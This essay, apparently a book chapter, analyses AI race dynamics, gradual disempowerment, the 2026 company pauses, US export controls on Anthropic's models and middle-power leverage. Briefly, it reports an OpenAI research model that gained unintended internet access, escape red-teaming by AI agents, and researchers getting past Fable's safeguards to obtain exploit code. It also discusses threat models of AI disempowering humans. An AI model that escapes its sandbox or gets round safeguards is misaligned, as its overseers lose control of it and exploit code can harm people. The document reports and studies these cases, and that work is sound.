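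A government may race out of ambition, because it prefers 4 to 3, or in self-defence, because it prefers 1 to 0. Without the ambition, racing alone might be worth only 2 to it. It would then rather hold back if its rival did too, but it can't be sure what the rival will do. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better only if p is more than one half. Two purely defensive governments will therefore both race if each thinks the other probably will, and an outsider could hardly tell them from two ambitious ones.

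Suppose a third country takes no part in the race. It has 5 units of AI capacity and the two rivals have 10 each, so its share of the total is 5 ÷ 25, or 20 per cent. If both rivals race to 40, thinking only of each other, the third country still has its 5 units, but its share falls to 5 ÷ 85, or about 6 per cent. To keep its 20 per cent, it would have had to quadruple its capacity to 20 units. The rivals are no better placed against each other than before, but their joint share has risen from 80 to about 94 per cent.

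The bystander's 5 units can process as many tax returns as before the race. Its smaller share matters more when it has to defend its networks against better-equipped attackers or bid against the rivals for scarce chips. The race gives the rivals a material lead, which is only one of the four conditions for hegemony. The bystander becomes dependent if it stops trying to keep pace and rents from one of the rivals.

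### When restraint can hold

In a single round, neither side can punish the other for racing. Suppose instead that the two countries choose again and again, and that each holds back until the other races, after which it races for ever. If δ is the probability that there will be another round, mutual restraint is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A country that breaks it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

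3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3

So restraint can hold if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round, but two countries that expect each other to race will still race. A government may also believe that the first country to automate AI research will win for good, and so expect no further rounds.

The calculation assumes that each side notices at once when the other cheats. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheater gets the payoff of 4 twice, and the threshold for δ rises from 33 to 58 per cent (√(1/3) ≈ 0.58). Verification matters because it shortens this delay. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply, but would find it much harder to tell what a company is training inside it.

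A shared fear of accidents changes the payoffs. If a country that races alone might lose control of its own systems, racing alone may be worth 2 to it instead of 4. The game then becomes the defensive one, in which both sides can hold back if they trust each other enough. If the danger made racing worse than holding back no matter what the other side did, neither would race. But if one side dismisses the danger, it will race, and the other must again choose between racing for 1 and holding back for 0.

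### Competition selects for adopters

The game assumes that governments calculate, but Allan Dafoe, co-author of the essay on structural risk, had earlier described a process that works even if they don't. *On Technological Determinism* (2015) proposes that military and economic competition keeps societies on certain technological paths. Societies use technology in many ways and for many reasons. When one of these ways makes a society richer or stronger in war, its neighbours either copy it or lose ground. Over time, practices that help societies compete spread, even if most people would have preferred others.

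A society can refuse a useful technology while it is sheltered from competition. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for more than two centuries, when the country was largely at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan bought modern weapons and then learned to make them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies that use AI (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that decides faster by letting AI systems choose suppliers and investments. Companies and workers will also invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people less able to compete with AI when it arrives.

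Selection works faster on companies than on states, because companies often go bankrupt, while conquest has eliminated few states since 1945. It works only if adopting AI brings an advantage, and Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests that the advantage can take decades to appear. Governments have sometimes agreed to forgo a weapon, as most did with the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly kept a large programme, the kind of cheating that verification is meant to catch.

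### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch asked what happens to such a process when one participant drops out. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. A robust agent-agnostic process does not depend much on who carries out which part. His examples include wars and economies. In an economy, for example, if one bakery closes because its owner has moral doubts about sugar, other bakeries sell the cakes instead.

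In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management and production one by one and trade increasingly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Competitive pressure to produce drives the process. A company that refused to automate would lose its customers to the others, so its refusal would change little except which companies belonged to the web.

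Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained in a comment as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" refers to the kind of explanation that works best. For these processes, looking at roles and market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, helps more than looking at what particular firms do. This approach fits some participants in AI better than others. If one frontier developer closed, its customers and many of its researchers would probably go to competitors, but if the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all the leading chips closed, nobody could replace it for years.

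One reader of Critch's essay asked where the harm would come from if every automated company faithfully served its shareholders. Such a company would join the web and produce as efficiently as the others, so it is unclear when it would start using its resources against its owners' interests. One answer is that people can own profitable companies and still suffer from what all the companies do together, as with pollution. But shareholders who still controlled their companies could support laws against that harm, so the story needs another reason why they would fail to act.

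### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, economies and governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so even a selfish ruler has to keep the population fairly healthy, educated and content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. AI could remove it by doing the work better or more cheaply.

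In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent, so people both produce most of the output and decide what much of it is. If AI did the work, less of the income would go to wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy does, from absolute disempowerment, in which they might not be able to afford land, energy or food.

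Governments depend on their citizens in several ways that AI could weaken:

- *Taxes.* A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has to care whether they can earn. Some oil states, which need their citizens' taxes less, have been less responsive to them.
- *Force.* Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove much of this restraint.
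- *Law.* Human officials use discretion when they apply rules. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI just to understand it.

States adopt AI to keep up with other states, and a government that kept people in charge of its defence and administration might fall behind one that did not. As in the race game, choices that each make sense alone could produce a result that few people want, without a plot by AI systems or anyone else.

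Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence governments, markets and culture have on each other can do harm as easily as it can keep them in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape policy and public opinion. A remedy in one area can also shift the problem to another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living while the government depended less and less on them.

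People might still notice what was happening and stop it. According to the paper, those who profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That would make resistance harder, but not impossible. Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states, because it has remained a responsive democracy despite its great oil wealth. Its democratic institutions are older than the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens at all.

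AI systems that reliably follow instructions could also help citizens understand legislation, organise, and monitor officials. Whether people lose influence would then depend on who can give the instructions, and so on how power is distributed among humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to disadvantage anyone who tells their systems to slow down or consult people more. That prediction is the hardest to test so far, because people still do most of the work, even in programming.

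Suppose, though, that the argument is right and AI systems gradually come to make most decisions in the American government and the largest American companies. Suppose also that foreign ministries still rent American models and follow American rules. The United States would still meet the four conditions for being a hegemon, because none of them concerns who makes the decisions inside the leading country. But its citizens would not have much influence over the country.

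A network of automated companies spread across many countries, like Critch's production web, would be a different case. Other countries could depend on it and follow its terms without being able to say which state led it. But the network would need data centres and power stations, which would be on some state's territory. The dominant position belongs to a state as long as people run its government and that government can cut off access to leading models, as Washington did in June 2026.

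### Pauses in 2026

If racing were the best choice regardless of what others did, no AI company would slow down alone. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits that prediction. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, it had made another pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same.

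Anthropic's actions fit less well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company therefore showed restraint in the months after it dropped its promise to do so. A developer that holds back a release loses revenue and perhaps reputation, but it can keep using the model and working on the next one.

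OpenAI went further in September and stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to stop too. Fear of accidents can explain such a pause without any agreement, because a company whose systems escape its control bears part of the damage. The pause was short and ended when OpenAI judged its defences good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said in October that they had not verified the repairs.

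On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Smaller-scale research continued, so the real loss was probably less (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety, security and related work.

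Outsiders can't verify most of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The newsletter accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors so in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic had meanwhile released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

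Not every company slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Companies can evidently step back for weeks or months without ruin, which the simple game does not predict. But no leading company has left the race, and each that stepped back decided for itself when to resume.

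### The campaign for common limits

The four biggest AI developers have asked for limits on everyone, which they would have little reason to do if they merely wanted to win. On 12 September, after Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, they endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, matched Amodei's promise to admit evaluators.

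In the game, this means asking someone to change the payoffs. A company that would lose by holding back alone can safely support a rule that binds all its competitors. However, agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a waiver so that the companies could coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A joint slowdown might both reduce the danger and protect the leaders from competition, so the companies' support for it does not show which of the two they want.

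In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published with the November announcement, Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his other proposals, including compulsory tests and audits, and powers for regulators to block training. On the same day, OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

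David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the proposals "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection. But exempting smaller companies doesn't help a newcomer, perhaps in a middle power, that is trying to become a frontier company.

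The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks the proposals are too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic itself speeds up the race. The company tries to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but its effort to lead also gives them a reason to race.

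As of 2 December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Even a binding law of the kind Amodei favours would do little for the bystander with 5 units of capacity. He prefers limits on what models can do to limits on compute. The leading companies could therefore keep building data centres while they waited, and the bystander's share would keep shrinking.

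### Talks between the United States and China

A country's laws can bind only the companies within its reach. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, President Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called them an AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

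These measures mainly address accidents. An incident channel can prevent a government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, and shared testing methods may give both sides a similar idea of the danger, which the game suggests is necessary for restraint. Neither measure lets one side see how fast the other is developing AI.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would limit one pressure that Dafoe and Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is to remove people because they are slow. Compliance would be hard to verify, since an officer who approves whatever the software proposes looks much like one who decides. The same day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI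 and Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The competition went on, and each government could describe its policy as a precaution against the other's. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own.

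## How dependence on foreign AI becomes political leverage

The chip controls that Washington tightened in November reached Chinese customers of data centres abroad because those data centres run on chips designed by American companies. Nvidia had sold the chips to make money, and the US government found a political use for them once buyers relied on them. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that much modern coercion develops in this order. Companies build international networks for efficiency and profit, and other countries come to depend on them. A government then discovers that it has power over the networks' busiest points.

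### Hubs and jurisdiction

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Increasing returns tend to concentrate the ties on a few nodes, which become hubs. One of Farrell and Newman's examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to tell each other about payments. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a system that a New York bank, now Citibank, was developing. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York.

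When SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. Twenty years later the European Commission ruled that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network to more institutions. The Commission wanted to protect competition, but its ruling made more institutions dependent on SWIFT. By 2016 the service connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

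None of these decisions had much to do with foreign policy. The US Treasury began demanding SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money only after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. SWIFT's founders had wanted to avoid depending on a single American bank, but they ended up creating a tool that governments could use against other countries.

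A government with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain had both powers before the First World War. London was the centre of shipping, finance and insurance, so British planners could see where strategic goods were going. Britain's near-monopoly of international communications also gave them a way to disrupt enemy economies. Germany responded by developing wireless.

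A government can make little use of a hub that it has no legal means to direct. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions to make them cut another country off from the network. If several states share control of the hubs, they have to act together to use them.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that networks reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. In AI, Keohane and Nye are right about models, since open-weight ones trail the frontier by only months. Farrell and Newman are right about chips, because nobody has found a quick alternative to Taiwan's factories.

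A frontier model is also not quite a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. Their argument excludes goods that have many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, and a ministry can replace one chatbot with another without anyone else having to switch. Chips and cloud computing fit the theory better. Even competing suppliers are a single hub for a government that can give orders to all of them.

The panopticon effect may also apply to AI, since people ask models confidential questions. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It has also promised to give the US government its threat reports before publishing them. A company subject to American law therefore holds foreign customers' questions, although neither practice gives officials routine access to them.

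### Unequal dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner when the partner would be hurt by losing the trade and would struggle to replace it, while the country itself could manage without it. If both sides would lose equally from a break, neither can gain much by threatening one. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but they made up less than 2 per cent of German imports. Germany cultivated this trade deliberately, but Hirschman thought similar imbalances could arise from ordinary commerce between large and small countries.

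Suppose a foreign AI service is worth 10 million a day to a country, beyond what the country pays for it, and the provider earns 1 million a day from it. The provider's government then orders a cut-off that lasts 180 days. A substitute takes 30 days to start and gives 80 per cent of the value. The country loses 10 million a day for 30 days and 2 million a day for the other 150, or 600 million in total. The provider loses 180 million.

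Now suppose the user has prepared a better substitute, which is ready in 5 days and gives 95 per cent of the value. Its loss falls to about 138 million, less than the provider's. In general, if the cut-off lasts at least as long as the substitute takes to start,

user's loss = v × [d + (1 − q) × (T − d)]

where v is the daily value of the service, d the number of days until the substitute starts, q the share of the value it provides, and T the length of the cut-off. The balance also depends on T, as the table shows for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 order.

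| Substitute | Length of cut-off | User's loss | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in 30 days, 80% of the value | 18 days | 180 million | 18 million |
| Ready in 30 days, 80% of the value | 180 days | 600 million | 180 million |
| Ready in 5 days, 95% of the value | 18 days | 57 million | 18 million |
| Ready in 5 days, 95% of the value | 180 days | 138 million | 180 million |

A cut-off shorter than 95 days favours the provider even against a prepared user, because the user's total losses are higher until then. An unprepared user loses more than the provider however long the cut-off lasts, because relying on a weaker substitute costs it 2 million a day, while the provider loses only 1 million.

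These figures understate the imbalance in one respect. Hirschman compared countries, but here a company bears the provider's loss while its government makes the decision. Even for the company, the loss may be small. For Anthropic, $180 million would have been 0.6 per cent of annualised revenue in the spring of 2026. The calculation also assumes that the user can still get the substitute. If the only good one comes from another American company, the same order could block it too, and the user would need a different one.

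In a 1978 essay, Hirschman criticised his earlier work for stopping at the imbalance. He now argued that officials in the weaker country think about the relationship constantly because so much depends on it, while those in the stronger country have other things to worry about. The weaker country may therefore try harder to escape its dependence than the stronger country tries to maintain it.

### The June 2026 order

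In April 2026 Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Through this defensive programme, Project Glasswing, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws before attackers could. Foreign governments wanted to take part. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls diplomats' frustration that only American organisations could join at first.

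On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

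Anthropic had discussed the expansion with the US government and planned to expand further. Even if nobody involved saw this as a way to gain influence over the new members, each was about to start relying on a model that Washington could withdraw.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. It did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

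According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and issued the order. When Anthropic repeated the tests, it found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. If this account is right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it says the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

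The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also covered Danes and Canadians.

Export law covers the release of technology, but someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its trained parameters or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that a foreign developer might copy a model's abilities by distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, reconstruct source code from it. An earlier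 regulation would have covered the parameters of advanced models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what legal authority it had for the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026), and a legal technology company sued five days later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Farrell and Newman's theory holds that a state needs suitable institutions before it can exploit a hub. But in June the department relied on a rule written for another purpose, and it worked because Anthropic complied at once.

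Washington probably wasn't trying to pressure its allies, since it asked them for nothing in return for access. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Another plausible explanation, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), is that the government wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable, and export controls were the available tool. In either case, a domestic dispute hurt the allies as a side effect, much as the Bundesbank's decisions hurt Italy and Britain in 1992.

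On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, describes them as major American firms and government agencies, and adds that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. A Canadian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model before the Canadian government could. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access had meanwhile set back allies' cyber capabilities.

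The same day, OpenAI introduced its new model series, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the government had requested the limit and that the company had told officials who the partners were. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and partners abroad. Later accounts differ on how voluntary the limit was, but OpenAI had good reason to agree, since its main competitor had just lost two products.

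The department dropped the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Washington later also lifted the limits on GPT-5.6. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt reports of serious misuse, and computing power for official tests. An American company made these concessions to its own government, and the foreign partners whose access was at stake had no part in them. When Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted, it was still negotiating with officials over giving its international partners access to Mythos 5.

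### How the allies reacted

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, calls the order the first effective use of the "kill switch" Europeans had long feared, the power to cut off foreign access to American AI. Several French politicians responded with arguments about independence. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the cut-off to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and his rival Bruno Retailleau wanted France to treat AI as it had treated nuclear power.

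The G7 leaders met in France that week. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects, and that the leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but countries would be doing something wrong if they accepted it and failed to diversify. Governments can no longer say they did not foresee a cut-off, as they could before June, so those that sign the same contracts now are accepting the risk.

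The immediate damage was small. AI Frontiers points out that GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable, stayed available, that open-weight models were only months behind, and that Europe had not yet built American models deeply into its public services. Most offices could easily switch to another model; the main exception was cyber defence. The European politician Aura Salla argued that Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards were insufficient, but Europe's refusal would not keep the models from attackers.

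The June order may do longer-lasting harm to the United States. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for alternatives, and Chancellor Merkel called for a European internet. Kerry expects the order to add to the same distrust and undermine Washington's effort to export American AI. He counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries.

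The aftermath of the Snowden affair is a reason to doubt that distrust alone ends dependence, though, because customers who want to leave a supplier still need an alternative. European courts have since struck down two agreements on transatlantic data transfers, but European governments still rent much of their computing from American companies.

### Counter-leverage

The American lead in AI also depends on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures the chips, South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that goes with them, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment. AI Frontiers concludes that the United States cannot sustain restrictions on model exports to countries whose components, talent and revenue it needs.

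China has shown that such a position can give a country leverage. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, admitted that China had "cornered the market". Farrell and Newman wrote that, as a result, Washington scaled back its own threats to persuade its adversaries not to cripple important parts of the American economy. Farrell quotes their article in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, where he argues that the United States had assumed it held all the chokepoints and now also has to deal with those held by other countries.

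China alone controls its rare earths, and its customers use up their stocks within months, while opening a new mine or refinery takes years. The Dutch government would find lithography much harder to use as leverage. ASML's machines go mostly to chipmakers in Asia, so an embargo meant to punish Washington would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea. Chipmakers could also keep using their existing machines, at least until those needed servicing. Anthropic disabled its models within hours, so a dispute over AI access could end before a lithography embargo had much effect.

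American companies also make essential parts of these machines, including the light source, which gives Washington influence over where they are sold. It has already persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Taiwan has the strongest position in chips, but it relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be very reluctant to use that position as leverage.

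These obstacles limit what a middle power can do with a chokepoint in a crisis, but the chokepoint may still be valuable beforehand. An American official who knows that a cut-off could disrupt the supply of chips has a reason to consult the Dutch first, and so does a company that depends on the chips. But this influence works only if officials think of it, and in June the Commerce Department consulted nobody outside.

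### Choices for middle powers

A government's best response also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) constructs four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" will be, meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

If progress is fast and the gap is large, the result is "Chokepoint World". A few companies have systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict them. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this world in the June order and expects harsher restrictions if progress accelerates. Governments could face very different demands in the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The table shows what each combination would mean for a country that relies on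 foreign models.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Losing access is very costly, and substitutes fall behind quickly | Strong AI is available to everyone, and countries that adapt slowly lose ground |
| Slow progress | Losing access is costly, but there is time to negotiate or build an alternative | A cut-off does little harm, and the gains go to whoever uses cheap models best |

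Winter-Levy acknowledges that the two questions are connected. If progress doubled in speed while open-weight models stayed four months behind, their 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index would grow to 16 points. So the world could move towards the top left of the table even if the followers fell no further behind in time.

Governments have tried several strategies, including national models, faster adoption and bets on new kinds of technology. Winter-Levy considers control of a chokepoint in the supply chain the most robust, because it is valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable when AI most threatens a middle power's standing. But a chokepoint is hard to acquire. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and few governments can wait forty years. A country that already makes something the industry needs, such as optics or electrical transformers, would do better to protect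 that position than to start a chip industry.

A country without a chokepoint can still raise the provider's loss in the cut-off example by becoming an important customer or hosting data centres. AI Frontiers recommends that Europe host data centres because developers are short of compute and will hesitate to lose a region that supplies it. However, American companies may own those data centres and would have to obey an American order about what runs in them. Alternatively, the country can reduce its own loss by keeping a substitute ready.

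Countries could work together on either of these. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. Spending supports the first half of this claim, as Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget.

Suppose ten countries are in the position of the unprepared user in the example. If one stops buying in protest, the provider loses 1 million a day, and if all ten do, it loses 10 million. They can also share the fixed cost of a substitute that none could afford alone. AI Frontiers mentions the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European countries bought and built together, as a model for joint projects of this kind.

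However, each of the ten would do even better if it obtained an exemption for itself, which a "trusted partner" scheme offers. The Biden administration's rule on AI chips had already put western European countries in a higher tier than many eastern ones, which gave members of the European Union different interests in the same dispute. A coalition would have to agree in advance that no member accepts better terms than the rest, and countries that rely on American troops would find that promise hard to keep.

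Kerry and his colleagues found that no country, including the United States and China, could develop AI entirely alone. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government decides which dependencies it is willing to accept. For a tax office, this might mean keeping an open-weight model installed on public servers and testing every few months whether staff can switch to it. In the example, this would cut the loss from 600 million to about 138 million. It would help a power grid's defenders less, because a lag of a few months matters more to them.

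## How widely shared models spread the same values and judgements

A government is less likely to notice a foreign model's influence than the loss of access to the model. If officials, journalists and students in many countries take their summaries and first drafts from the same few models, they may come to share the assumptions in those texts, including those about which countries deserve trust. Dependence on these models could then help produce acceptance, one of the four conditions for hegemony.

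Widely shared models could reorder global power by spreading the same values only if the models have a cultural or political slant, using them changes what people write or believe, and those changes affect how states deal with each other. Many studies have found a slant. A few controlled experiments have shown that AI suggestions change people's writing, but there is much less evidence of lasting changes in belief. Nobody appears to have measured an effect on relations between states.

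### From training text to default answers

Developers build a chat model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. During post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on the judgements of raters, who compare answers and mark the better one. The finished chat model has default answers, which people get unless they ask for something different.

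Someone makes a decision at every step, but usually nobody decides what the steps add up to.

| Step | What someone chooses | What usually nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Which texts to collect and filter | Which countries and languages produced most of the web |
| Post-training | Instructions for raters, example answers, topics to refuse | The combined effect of thousands of separate ratings |
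| Default answers | How the product behaves without special instructions | Which food or festival the model suggests first |
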